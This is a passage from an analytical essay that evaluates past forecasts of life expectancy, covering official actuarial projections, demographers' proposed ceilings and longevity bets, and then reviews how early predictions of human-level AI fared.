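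The American actuaries cite a 2016 study in which medical researchers at Johns Hopkins University predicted progress against each cause of death up to 2040. They say it corroborates the Trustees' assumptions and point to the close match for cancer and respiratory disease at ages 85 and over. For cardiovascular disease in the same age group, however, the researchers expected death rates to fall by 0.5% to 0.6% a year, while the Trustees assume 1.5% in the long run. The actual decline from 2014 to 2024 was about 0.8% a year. The two forecasts cover different years, but the study only weakly supports the Trustees' assumption about this major cause of death.

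Oppers and colleagues list the Social Security Administration among the bodies that prefer the Lee–Carter model, but the agency says its actuaries have projected mortality by cause of death for decades. The choice of method made little difference in this case. In 2016 Lee projected American death rates from the trend of 1950 to 2011, and the effect on Social Security's finances over 75 years was about the same as with the Trustees' own rates.

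### Decades of projections that were too low

A 2000 study by John Bongaarts and Rodolfo Bulatao found that 20-year forecasts of life expectancy for Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United States were too low by an average of three years, according to Oppers and colleagues at the IMF. The IMF team estimated that if everyone again lived three years longer than expected, the extra living costs would equal 25% to 50% of a year's national income.

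Oppers and colleagues blame forecasters for assuming that improvement would slow down, and there is good evidence that many did. Keilman reports in *Increasing (but insufficient?) optimism about future life expectancy* that Norway's 1990 forecast held life expectancy constant after 2010 and Denmark's 1997 forecast held it constant after 2012. French forecasters assumed a ceiling on life expectancy until 1986. In the early 1970s, official forecasts in six European countries put men's life expectancy in 2000 at 70–72 years. By the late 1990s, they put it at about 76.

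The caution was understandable, because men's life expectancy had improved slowly in the 1950s and early 1960s and had fallen in some countries. Forecasters gave too much weight to those years and did not foresee the drop in deaths from heart disease. Keilman calls this "assumption drag", a term the political scientist William Ascher used in 1978 for forecasters' habit of favoring recent data over the long-term trend.

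But cautious judgement can't be the whole explanation, because forecasts made without any judgement about the future were also too low. *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* (2008), a Social Security working paper, tested the Lee–Carter model on 16 industrialised countries. The author fitted the model to data up to 1979, forecast the following 23 to 25 years, then added a year of data and repeated the process until the data ran out. Although the model assumes no slowdown, the large majority of its life expectancy forecasts were too low, and that share grew with the horizon. A rival model that gave each age group its own trend produced much the same error. The forecasts were too low because death rates among the old had started to fall faster than past data suggested.

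The three-year figure also comes from old forecasts, since any 20-year forecast that Bongaarts and Bulatao could score by 2000 was made in 1980 or earlier. The US Trustees' 1980 forecast for 2000 was already closer, off by less than two years for either sex.

### Norway's moving forecast for 2050

Norway has revised its projections for 2050 often enough to show whether forecasters learned from these misses. The table combines Keilman's figures for 1993 and 2018 with two later projections, one from Statistics Norway's *Norway's 2024 national population projections* (2024) and one from *Nasjonale befolkningsframskrivinger 2026* ("National population projections 2026") by Tømmerås, Thomas and colleagues (2026).

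| Published | Men's life expectancy in 2050 | Women's life expectancy in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 79 | 84.5 |
| 2018 | 87 | 89 |
| 2024 | 86.0 | 88.3 |
| 2026 | 85.8 | 88.5 |

The eight-year rise in the forecasts for men between 1993 and 2018 is a revision rather than a measured error, because none of these forecasts has reached its target date. But the 1993 forecast is already very likely to prove too low. By 2018 Norwegian men had a life expectancy of about 81, two years more than it had projected for 2050.

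The pattern of revisions is also evidence of bias. Forecasters who expect to raise a figure next time should raise it now, so their revisions ought to go up about as often as down. Statistics Norway raised its figure for men at almost every update between 1990 and 2018.

Keilman extended the trend in past revisions and got a life expectancy of 97 for Norwegian men in 2050. Keilman thought that a bit high, but expected the true figure to be closer to 97 than to 87. Statistics Norway has since lowered its projection for men twice.

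Keilman's forecast now looks very unlikely to come true. To finish closer to 97 than to 87, men's life expectancy would have to pass 92 in 2050, up from 81.8 in 2025, which means gaining over 0.4 years per calendar year. *Increasing life expectancy and the growing elderly population* (Brunborg, 2012) described life expectancy in the whole Norwegian population as rising rapidly, by about a quarter of a year per year. At that pace men would reach about 88 in 2050, roughly the top of Tømmerås and colleagues' range of 83.5 to 87.9. Keilman was right that the old forecasts had been too low, but mistakenly treated the forecasters' past errors as a trend that would continue.

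### Britain's switch from too low to too high

British projections of life expectancy have now been both too low and too high. From the 1980s to the 2000s they were repeatedly too low, especially for men, because death rates at older ages fell faster than projected. From the 1990s, much of that fall came from better prevention, drugs and faster treatment for heart disease. Oppers and colleagues plotted forecasts made between 1971 and 2010 for British men and found that each had been too low.

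Progress slowed sharply around 2011. Figures collected by the Social Security Administration show that British life expectancy rose by 2.6 years between 2000 and 2010, from 77.8 to 80.4, but by only 0.7 years between 2011 and 2019. *Calibrating tomorrow* acknowledges that the British projections became too high even before Covid-19. It suggests that the easier gains against heart disease had run out and that pressure on health and social care after the financial crisis probably contributed.

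In the IMF's warning of April 2012, Oppers and colleagues wrote that improvement had not slowed down, but in Britain it had just begun to slow. Anyone who responded by adding three years to the latest British projection would have made it even less accurate over the next few years.

The Office for National Statistics has since cut its long-run assumption only slightly, from the 1.2% a year it had used since 2010 to 1.1% in its latest projections. That is reasonable if the slowdown is another temporary one, but the new rate is still much too high if the slowdown is permanent.

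### How turning points caused the American errors

The US record shows most clearly how such errors happen, because the actuaries have checked their own projections. In 2015 the Social Security Administration published *Accuracy of Mortality Projections in Trustees Reports*, which compares projections of life expectancy at 65 with later data. Life expectancy at that age has risen quickly in some periods and slowly in others.

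| Period | Yearly fall in death rates at 65 and over | Later reports that relied on this trend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1982 | 1.86% | 1982 and 1987 | Life expectancy too high |
| 1982–1999 | 0.25% | 2007 | Life expectancy too low |
| 1999–2010 | 1.62% | 2012 to 2014 | Too early to score in 2015 |

Death rates first fell quickly as Medicare and Medicaid expanded public health insurance. When that period ended, the actuaries kept projecting rapid improvement in the near term. By 2007 they had come to expect slow progress, just as death rates were starting to fall quickly again.

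Old data made this worse, because the figures behind each report ended about four years before publication. The data for the 2007 report ended in about 2003, and large improvements followed in 2004, 2006, 2007 and 2009. Even with up-to-date data, the actuaries would have needed several years to tell a new trend from chance variation.

Missing a turning point can cause a large error. Suppose someone in 1982 had assumed that death rates would keep falling by 1.86% a year through 1999. They actually fell by 0.25% a year, so the projected rates for 1999 would have been about 24% too low, as if everyone over 65 had the death risk of someone three years younger. The Trustees' actual error was smaller because their method moves gradually towards a long-run rate.

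Women accounted for most of the early error. Older women's death rates had fallen by 2.1% a year in the first fast spell, then did not fall between 1982 and 1999. Older men's had fallen by 1.6% a year in the first spell and continued to fall by about 0.5% a year in the second period. The projections made in the 1980s were therefore far too high for women but reasonably close for men.

The reports of 1992, 1997 and 2002 looked accurate when the actuaries checked them against data up to 1998, but both the reports and the check relied on data from the period of slow improvement. The reports then missed the fast improvement after 2003. A forecaster can build a good record by extending a trend that has not yet turned, so a fair test has to include at least one turning point.

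The choice of data can also make projections look wrong when they aren't. Social Security measures deaths after 65 with Medicare records, while many researchers use the Human Mortality Database, which combines death registrations with census estimates. Between 1982 and 2010, life expectancy at 65 rose by 0.4 years more in the database than in the Medicare records. Scoring the Trustees' projections against the database would make them look up to 0.4 years too low.

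The actuaries were right when they wrote in 2015 that another turning point might already have happened. Death rates at 65 and over fell by only 0.57% a year between 2009 and 2024, a period that includes the pandemic. American life expectancy at birth rose only from 78.4 to 78.7 years between 2010 and 2019, so the slowdown began before the pandemic. The reports of 2012 to 2014 had projected faster gains for several years. Their projections were close for 2011 and 2012 but probably too high after that.

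### The projections for 2056

The current American projections of period life expectancy at birth in 2056 are fairly close together:

| Body | Date of projection | Life expectancy in 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security Administration | 2026 | 81.7 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 2026 | 82.3 |
| Census Bureau | 2023 | 83.8 |

Social Security projects that American life expectancy will rise by 2.8 years over the three decades from 2026, and the Congressional Budget Office projects a rise of 3.3 years. Both are slower rates of increase than in 1980 to 2010, when life expectancy rose by 4.8 years, but faster than in 2010 to 2023, when it made no net gain.

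The range of likely outcomes is probably wider than the 2.1 years between the lowest and highest figures. All three bodies study the same country's past, so a break with that past could make all of them wrong in the same direction. Bongaarts and Bulatao found an average error over 20 years that was larger than this gap, and these projections extend 30 years ahead.

Official ranges need similar caution. The Office for National Statistics publishes low and high variants with long-run improvement rates of 0.5% and 1.5% a year, and *Calibrating tomorrow* warns that the true range is likely to be much wider. The Social Security Trustees use rates of 0.26% and 1.15% a year at ages 65 and over for their low and high scenarios. Every spell in the table of American errors falls outside that range. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Trustees' range is for a 75-year average, in which fast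 and slow spells would partly cancel. But it does mean the range is a poor guide to the next ten or fifteen years.

Formal statistical ranges have also had a mixed record. *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* tested the Lee–Carter model and found that its 90% ranges for life expectancy at birth were too wide in most countries, where they contained the outcome nearly every time. The model's ranges for death rates at the oldest ages were much too narrow.

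The formula helps to explain this. If old people's death rates have responded weakly to the index in the past, their b values are small, so the model gives those rates a narrow range of possible futures. This matters for pensions, which depend on how long old people live. The working paper also forecast the ratio of children and old people to people of working age. In eight of the 16 countries, the model's 90% range never contained the actual ratio at horizons of 16 years or more.

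These errors are all far too small to support the advocates' dates. A projection that is three years too low after twenty years underestimates the gain in life expectancy by 0.15 years per calendar year, while escape velocity requires a gain of more than one year per calendar year. The fastest sustained fall in older Americans' death rates since 1900 was 1.86% a year, from 1968 to 1982, less than a fifth of the pace that escape velocity would need.

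### What extrapolation does well

Extrapolation works best over periods long enough to include both fast and slow spells. American death rates at 65 and over fell by an average of about 0.78% a year between 1900 and 1982. Projecting that average forward from 1982 would have given death rates about 8% too low for 1999 and about 2% too high for 2009. The projection would have missed every turning point, but its death rate for 2024 would have been only about 1% too low.

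That result was partly luck, since an average starting in 1936 would have given 1.2% a year and a much larger error. It still shows why a long-run average can be useful to a pension fund even when it predicts the next decade poorly. The Trustees assume a rate close to such an average. They expect death rates at 65 and over to fall by 0.67% a year from 2024 to 2100, compared with 0.77% a year from 1900 to 2024.

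Extrapolation misses turning points because earlier death rates usually don't reflect their causes. For example, nobody could have predicted Medicare from the mortality data of the early 1960s. A forecaster who studies causes is more likely to foresee such a change, but must also judge its size and timing. The Social Security Administration's review says there is "no understood basis for predicting cycles" in mortality improvement.

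Medical breakthroughs can quickly make forecasts wrong. In the 1980s, companies began buying life insurance policies from people with AIDS, who were then expected to live only months. As Oppers and colleagues describe, effective drug combinations then arrived in the mid-1990s. People typically survived about 11 years after infection with HIV without treatment, but a 20-year-old who received treatment could expect to live almost another 50. The investors had to keep paying premiums for people who lived much longer than expected.

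That breakthrough transformed the outlook for people with one disease, but it came while death rates among older Americans as a whole were falling slowly. A treatment for ageing would affect nearly everyone, and the official projections leave it out. The Social Security Administration's actuaries accept that altering the ageing process may be possible, but see "no clear evidence" that anyone will achieve it within 75 years. If someone did, the first few years of falling death rates would look much like the start of another period of fast improvement. The actuaries' current method would raise the starting improvement rate, then bring it back towards the long-run rate by 2050 unless the Trustees changed that rate.

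## Have academic demographers done better?

Academic demographers have forecast life expectancy both too low and too high. Some proposed limits that women in at least one country later passed. Others extended a linear trend that began in 1840, and by 2019 that trend line was two to three years too high. Official projections were typically off by about as much over twenty years, but most were too low.

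### Ceilings

In 1928 Louis Dublin, a statistician at an American insurance company, used US data to estimate how far death rates could fall and concluded that life expectancy could not exceed 64.75 years. Women in New Zealand had already passed that figure in 1921, but Dublin had no data on them. Later authors set higher limits.

| Author | Limit in years | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin, 1928 | 64.75 | New Zealand women had passed it in 1921 |
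| Ryder, 1975 | 85.6 for women, 82.5 for men | Japanese women had passed theirs by 2007 |
| Fries, 1980 | About 85 | Japanese women had passed it by 2007 |
| Olshansky and colleagues, 1990 | About 85 | Japanese women had passed it by 2007, but Olshansky says it applies to both sexes together |

The Japanese figure for 2007 was 86.0 years, according to Christensen, Doblhammer and colleagues (2009), in *Ageing populations*.

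Wilmoth's *In Search of Limits* (1997) found weaknesses in the methods behind such limits. James Fries had compared the ages to which newborns and old people could expect to live. The age was higher for old people but had been rising faster for newborns. Fries extended both trends as straight lines until they met, at about age 85 in 2045. Wilmoth objected that nothing explains why both trends would run straight until 2045 and then suddenly stop. They could just as well draw closer without ever meeting.

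Norman Ryder noticed that ages at death become more alike as life expectancy rises, and calculated the point at which everybody would die at the same age. He did not press this as a prediction. Wilmoth pointed out that ages at death could become more alike while steadily rising.

Other demographers divided causes of death into outside causes, such as infections, which medicine might eliminate, and internal causes, which it could not. Wilmoth doubted this division. Infections and accidents also kill more people at older ages, perhaps because older bodies are weaker, and death rates from supposedly internal causes vary widely between populations and over time.

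Jay Olshansky and colleagues calculated how far death rates would have to fall to reach a target life expectancy. Olshansky recalls in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* that curing cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy and curing heart disease about 4.5. Curing every fatal disease would raise it to about 90. The gains are small because someone who avoids dying of cancer at 80 soon faces a high risk of dying from something else.

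Olshansky describes the 1990 limit as 88 for women and 82 for men, or about 85 overall. Japan's combined life expectancy before the pandemic was 84.5, just below the limit as he describes it. But *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the longevity news site Lifespan.io, reports that the richest 1% of American men already had a life expectancy of 87 in 2014. Rich men are a selected group, partly because poor health reduces earnings. Even so, a life expectancy five years above the limit suggests that 82 reflects ordinary living conditions more than male biology.

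Wilmoth also reported a more direct test. If rich countries were close to a limit, those with the lowest death rates among the old should be improving most slowly, which would produce a clear positive correlation between a country's death rate and its pace of improvement. A 1994 study of 27 developed countries found correlations at ages 80 to 99 of −0.10 for men and −0.35 for women. Without Eastern Europe, they were 0.30 and 0.07. Wilmoth concluded that no limit was in sight, which is a weaker claim than that none exists.

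### A straight line since 1840

*Best-practice life expectancy* is the highest national life expectancy recorded in a given year. Women hold the record, first in Sweden, at about 46 years in 1840, and most recently in Japan. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that the record had risen by about a quarter of a year per year for 160 years. They noted that experts had repeatedly announced ceilings and been wrong. If the trend continued, they wrote, the record would rise from roughly 85 to 100 in about six decades.

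The forecast was accurate at first. Adding a quarter of a year per year from 2002 gives a little over 86 for 2007, and the record that year was 86.0. But Spijker, Kashnitsky and colleagues (2021), in *Will half of the 2000 birth cohort reach 100?*, calculated that the record rose by only 0.15 years per year between 2009 and 2019. On the old trend, Japanese women should have reached 90 by 2019, but their life expectancy was just over 87. Extending the forecast rate from the actual 2002 record still overshoots by about two years.

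The forecast that the record will reach 100 around 2062 is still open. Meeting it would require the record to rise by about 0.3 years per year from 2019, twice its recent pace of 0.15. At the recent pace, the record will reach 99.4 in 2100 and 100 a few years later, about four decades late.

Ten slow years don't prove that the trend has ended. Wilmoth describes a plateau in American death rates from about 1954 to 1968, when the gains from antibiotics had largely run out. The rates then fell rapidly.

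Critics had doubted the line before it failed. Vallin and Meslé (2010) argued in *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* that the line was several segments with different causes. Life expectancy rose fastest while countries were defeating infectious diseases, and more slowly once most of the gains came from treating and preventing heart disease. The next segment would depend on innovations whose form and timing nobody knew. They thought that life expectancy could reach 100, but that nobody could say whether or when it would.

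Some of the early data were also poor. Spijker and colleagues note that Norway's registers missed deaths between 1840 and 1860, and that the New Zealand figures for 1875 to 1925 cover only the non-Maori population, a small group of unusually healthy and prosperous immigrants. Without these figures, the record rose by 0.31 years per year from 1870 to 1960 and by 0.23 from 1960 to 2009. The apparent constancy came partly from averaging over bad data and different eras. (The same objection weakens the claim that New Zealand had disproved Dublin's ceiling before he published it, although women in several other countries passed 64.75 in the 1930s.)

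Vallin and Meslé have the better record so far. They gave no number to score, but they identified a real weakness in the line. Oeppen and Vaupel's forecast was more useful to a pension planner because it could be proved wrong, and for its first few years it was closer to the actual figures than any of the old ceilings.

### Why saving infants adds more years

Preventing a death raises life expectancy more when it adds more years of life. Suppose that out of every 1,000 people born, doctors save ten babies who would have died at birth, and these babies live to 80. That adds 800 years of life, which raises life expectancy by 0.8 years. If doctors instead save ten people aged 85, who live for another seven years, life expectancy rises by only 0.07 years.

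A country can prevent most infant deaths only once. In Switzerland, 26 of every 1,000 babies died in infancy in 1950, and preventing all those deaths would have raised life expectancy by about two years. Where only three in 1,000 die, preventing every infant death would add about a quarter of a year.

Christensen and colleagues calculated how much each age group contributed to the rise in women's record life expectancy. Girls under 15 contributed 62% of the rise between 1850 and 1900, but only 6% between 1990 and 2007. The share from women over 80 grew from less than 1% to 42%.

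For life expectancy to keep rising in a straight line, death rates among the old therefore have to fall faster than before. Adults' risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age, so a 10% cut in death rates delays death by about a year on average. Raising life expectancy by a quarter of a year every year would require death rates to fall by about 2.5% a year, which is faster than older Americans' death rates have ever fallen for long.

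*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) is the largest recent test of the slowdown. It studies cohort life expectancy, the average lifespan of people born in the same year, in 23 rich countries. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, whose lives are nearly complete, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. At that pace, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average.

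For people born between 1939 and 2000, the researchers combined the deaths already recorded with forecasts of the rest. They used six methods, including the Lee–Carter model and the United Nations' own projections. Every method predicted that gains in life expectancy in the leading country would slow to between 0.22 and 0.29 years (roughly 2.5 to 3.5 months) per birth year. None predicted that any of these birth cohorts would live to 100 on average.

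Lee–Carter forecasts have often been too low, so the researchers checked whether their methods were biased. They hid the later deaths of people born from 1919 to 1938 and forecast them with five of the six methods. For the leading country, the Lee–Carter forecasts missed by an average of 2.4 years, mostly because they were too low. The same model's forecasts for people born from 1939 to 1958 fall 3.0 years below the old trend, so a repeat of its past error could account for 79% of that gap.

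Another method, CP-splines, missed by only 0.4 years in the test, and its forecasts fall 2.75 years below the old trend. Past error could explain just 13% of that gap, so the slowdown is probably real. But CP-splines, which had the best test result for the leading country, also predicts the mildest slowdown, 37% compared with 52% for the most pessimistic method. That gives an outsider reason to lean towards the milder figure.

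The stronger evidence for a slowdown comes from survival in early childhood, which is already known because everyone in the study has passed the age of five. In Switzerland, better survival among children under five contributed 0.24 years to the average gain in life expectancy per birth year between 1900 and 1938, but only 0.07 years between 1939 and 2000. That drop accounts for 54% of the predicted slowdown, and ages up to 20 account for 70%.

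Andrade and colleagues also tested a forecast in which death rates fall twice as fast as predicted. The average gain in Switzerland rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well short of the old pace, so ordinary medical progress would be unlikely to restore the old trend. This result is little evidence about escape velocity, which would require death rates to fall several times faster than even the doubled forecast assumes.

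### Will most children born since 2000 reach 100?

In 2009 Christensen and colleagues forecast that most babies born since 2000 in countries with high life expectancy would live to 100 if past progress continued. They held death rates below age 50 at their 2006 level and assumed that death rates at older ages would fall fast enough to raise period life expectancy by 0.2 years per year. On those assumptions, half of the babies born in 2000 would still be alive at 104 in Japan, 102 in France, 101 in the United States and 99 in Germany.

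Nobody can check this forecast until 2100, but its main assumption already looks doubtful. Spijker and colleagues' figures show that even record life expectancy rose by less than 0.2 years per year after 2009, and American life expectancy stalled. The forecast is conditional, but, as with the official projections, that does not excuse an error.

James Vaupel, who co-wrote both the 2002 line and the 2009 forecast, defended them in a later review, *Demographic Perspectives on the Rise of Longevity* (Vaupel, Villavicencio and Bergeron-Boucher, 2020). The review again assumed a gain of 0.2 years per year and used newer data. The age that half of Americans born in 2000 would reach fell from 101 to 97, and the American figure reached 100 only for those born in 2015. The French and Japanese figures each fell by just one year. The review still says that most children alive today in countries with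 long lives will reach 100 if past progress continues, but warns that life expectancy might hardly rise or might rise much faster than before.

The cohort study does not refute the 2009 forecast outright. Half of a group can reach 100 even if its average lifespan is below 100, because people who die young pull the average down. Andrade and colleagues' results imply an average of roughly 93 to 98 years for women born in the leading country in 2000. At the top of that range, about half of those women would reach 100. Men die younger and most countries trail the leader, so the forecast looks unlikely for whole populations in Germany, Britain and the United States. Spijker and colleagues reached a similar preliminary view, that it would probably hold only in the regions where people live longest.

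Even this range is uncertain. The French demographic institute INED points out that people born in 1940 had already lived 85 years by 2025, so demographers have about 20 years left to project. For people born in 2000, they must project about 80 years.

### Olshansky's 2024 study

In 2024, 34 years after setting his limit, Olshansky and three colleagues published *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*, which University of Illinois Chicago describes in *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. They used death rates from 1990 to 2019 for the eight countries with the longest-lived populations (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), Hong Kong and the United States. They examined whether life expectancy was rising by 0.3 years per year, which they defined as *radical life extension*.

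Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of 6.5 years in the 29 years after 1990, less than the 8.7 years that a gain of 0.3 years per year would have produced. Death rates at 65 and over fell by 30.2% over the same period, or about 1.2% a year. Another fall of that size over the next three decades would add only an estimated 2.5 years to life expectancy.

The benchmark makes the shortfall look larger than it is. Oeppen and Vaupel's line rose by 0.25 years per year, which would have meant a gain of about 7.2 years. The actual gain averaged 0.22 years per year, almost the same as the rise in record life expectancy between 1960 and 2009. South Korea's rapid catch-up may have raised that average, and progress was slower in the later years. But the results are much better evidence against radical life extension, as the study defines it, than against steady progress.

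*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports the study's finding that raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would take a 9.5% cut in death rates, which fits the rule that a 10% cut adds about a year. Raising women's from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3% cut, which is hard to reconcile with the study's own estimate that a 30.2% fall in death rates at 65 and over would add 2.5 years.

The study also puts the average chance of surviving to 100 at 5.1% for women and 1.8% for men, with the highest figures in Hong Kong, at 12.8% and 4.4%. These look like period figures, which are calculated as if today's newborns will face today's death rates all their lives. If so, they can't be compared directly with the 2009 forecast, which assumed that death rates would keep falling for a century. They do show how much further death rates would have to fall for most people to reach 100.

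Olshansky attributes the slowdown to ageing itself. He argues that as more people survive to old age, curing one disease gains them less time before another kills them. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that ageing caused the recent slowdown. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026) examined 450 regions in 13 Western European countries between 1992 and 2019 in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*. The annual decline in women's risk of dying between ages 55 and 74 slowed from 2.1% in the 1990s to 0.7% in the 2010s. For ages 75 to 84, the annual decline barely changed, from 1.5% to 1.4%.

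If a biological limit were responsible, progress should have slowed most at the oldest ages. The European pattern suggests instead causes such as smoking, diet, alcohol and poor access to care. *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021*, an analysis of causes of death, similarly found that declines in death rates from heart disease and cancer slowed in many countries after 2011.

Bonnet and colleagues also found that progress had held up better in the regions with the highest life expectancy. In the bottom tenth of regions, men's yearly gains in life expectancy fell from 129 days in the 1990s to 59 days in the 2010s. In the top tenth, they fell only from 90 days to 77. The researchers call progress in the top regions remarkably stable and take it as a sign that human life expectancy has not reached its limits.

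That is a generous description of the results for women. Their yearly gains in the top tenth fell by about a quarter, from 60 days to 44. In the single region with the highest life expectancy for women, the gain in the 2010s was 48 days a year, compared with about 90 on Oeppen and Vaupel's line. The researchers also updated their choice of leading regions over time. The regions that led in the 1990s did slow down, but others overtook them. A series that always follows the current leaders, as best-practice life expectancy does, can keep rising even when every individual region eventually slows.

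### Therapies that do not exist yet

Advocates of life extension mostly accepted the study's data and objected to its title. De Grey told Lifespan.io that the study provides solid evidence that lifespans will rise by more than another decade only if medicine achieves fundamental breakthroughs against ageing, but no reason to call those breakthroughs implausible. Mark Hamalainen of the Longevity Biotech Fellowship, which campaigns for extreme life extension, said that the study covered only what existing research methods could achieve.

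Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* gives a historical argument for the same reply. Past gains in life expectancy came from public health, greater wealth and drugs that treat the consequences of ageing, not its causes. Companies have been trying to treat ageing itself for barely a decade. More than seventy years of the century remain, and medicine has changed enormously since the 1950s, so the editor thinks it strange to bet against large gains by 2100.

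Olshansky and his co-authors concede much of this. Their conclusion calls radical life extension implausible "until it becomes possible to modulate the biological rate of aging", and Olshansky describes the limit as "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall". The paper's title reads as a forecast for the whole century, but the forecast in the text is conditional. If a treatment for ageing works, they can say that their condition no longer holds. They also write that it is difficult to justify any numerical estimate of what future treatments will do, and they give no probability that such a treatment will arrive. De Grey does give odds, although the dates he attaches to them have slipped.

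Past trends carry some information about new therapies, and the advocates go too far if they conclude otherwise. The rise in record life expectancy since 1840 includes the effects of many treatments invented after it began, such as antibiotics and drugs for high blood pressure. Together with better sanitation and nutrition, these treatments never raised the record by much more than 0.3 years per year over a long period. This suggests that even very important inventions spread slowly and help only some of the people who would otherwise have died.

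Unlike earlier medicine, a drug that slowed ageing would reduce the risk of nearly every fatal disease at once, so it would avoid the problem that limits the gain from curing cancer alone. Olshansky agrees, and favours research into such drugs for that reason. He and de Grey disagree mainly about how likely the drugs are to work and how large their effect would be, and mortality data from before the drugs exist can't settle either question.

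### The bet on a 150-year-old

In 2000 the biologist Steven Austad said that the first person to reach 150 was probably already alive, and Olshansky bet against it. According to Fight Aging!'s *The Long Term Wager on Living to 150*, on 15 September that year each man put $150 into an investment fund and signed a contract that awards the money to the winner or his descendants in 2150. Austad wins only if someone has reached 150 and is of sound mind.

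McCann reported at the time, in *Wanna Bet?*, that Olshansky expected an upper limit of 130 and that the fund might grow to $500 million. Without further contributions, reaching that sum would take a return of about 10% a year for 150 years. If someone lives to 140, Olshansky will have been wrong about the limit but will still win the bet.

Extending past trends also favours Olshansky. Vaupel and colleagues found that the age of the world's oldest person has risen by about 0.12 years per year. Jeanne Calment of France, who died in 1997 at 122, holds the record for the longest lifespan. Adding 0.12 years per year to her age gives about 140 in 2150, well past 130 but ten years short of the 150 Austad needs.

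Death rates at extreme ages support the same conclusion. Vaupel and colleagues cite studies in which the yearly risk of death levels off at about 50% after age 105 or 110. If so, no age is strictly impossible, but a 110-year-old would have about a one in a trillion chance of surviving the forty years to 150.

Calment's record has stood for 29 years. This is weak evidence for the fixed limit that some people infer from it, because an earlier record lasted 52 years. Researchers also disagree about how surprising the wait is. One team put the chance of a new record between 1997 and 2017 at about 20%, while another estimated 75% for roughly the same period.

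The bet remains open. In October 2024 Austad told Lifespan.io that Olshansky's new study "changes nothing about our bet", because both men had agreed from the start that Austad could win only with a breakthrough against ageing, probably by the middle of this century. The youngest people who could win it for him turn 50 in 2050. If no such treatment exists by then, his chances will have fallen sharply, though the fund doesn't pay out until 2150.

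## How did predictions of human-level AI made before 2016 fare?

Since the 1950s, scientists have been predicting when we will have *human-level AI*, meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Many of the predicted dates have passed, and nearly all were too early, often by decades. But only a handful of people made the famous early forecasts, and some of the sceptics who disputed those forecasts were also wrong.

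### The famous forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, a signed error of −30 years. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". That was wrong too, but Muehlhauser, who tracked down the original texts, found it less extravagant in context, because Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, in operating machinery such as earth movers, in some problem solving and in face-to-face services.

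The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that someone would build one within a century, which Good thought more likely than not. In 1962 Good gave 1978 as the date of an "explosive development in science" led by machines, and in 1970 moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, Good's central date slipped 15 years, from 1979 to 1994, much faster than Aubrey de Grey's dates for longevity escape velocity did.

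Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". Counting a generation as 30 years, that prediction had failed by 1997. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quotes him making a more extreme prediction, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. This quotation should not count against Minsky, because he denied having said it and the reporter made errors elsewhere. The reporter called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot crossing the moon for months when, according to one historian, it could barely manage a straight corridor.

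Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 1950 he expected machines to fool the judge 30% of the time by 2000. Language models were doing so in five-minute tests by 2024. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes Ray Kurzweil's prediction that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". By Turing's standard that has already happened, but Kurzweil has a bet on the question that requires hours of conversation.

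In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's computing power by 2030. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

| Forecast | Date named | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: machines fool 30% of judges | 2000 | Wrong, about 24 years too early |
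| Simon, 1957: a computer is chess champion | 1967 | Wrong, 30 years too early |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Wrong |
| Good, 1962: machines cause an explosion in science | 1978 | Wrong |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | About 1997 | Wrong |
| Good, 1970: an ultraintelligent machine | 1984–2004 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988: a $1,000 computer matches the brain's power | 2030 | Right, on Moravec's estimate of the brain |
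| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Right on a short test, open on a long one |

Moravec's forecast succeeded only for hardware. He estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion calculations a second, and cheap computers reached that speed years ahead of his date without becoming intelligent. Hardware speed could predict when AI would arrive only if somebody also knew how to program it by then.

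### The sceptics' record

A claim that machines will never do something has no deadline, but a single success refutes it. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that translation requires intuition, which computers cannot have. Computers now translate routinely, so Taube was wrong. He also seems to have argued that machine learning was impossible, though he admitted that programs had already learned to play draughts.

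The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is harder to judge. In 1965 he wrote that no chess program could yet play even at amateur level, which people often misreport as a claim that computers would never play good chess. A program beat him two years later, which was embarrassing, but his statement described the programs of 1965 and was not a forecast. Dreyfus did often say that something was impossible for a "digital computer", and several of those claims, taken literally, are now false. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time, and judges his criticism of those methods largely correct. That reading is fair, as long as Simon's predictions are also read in context.

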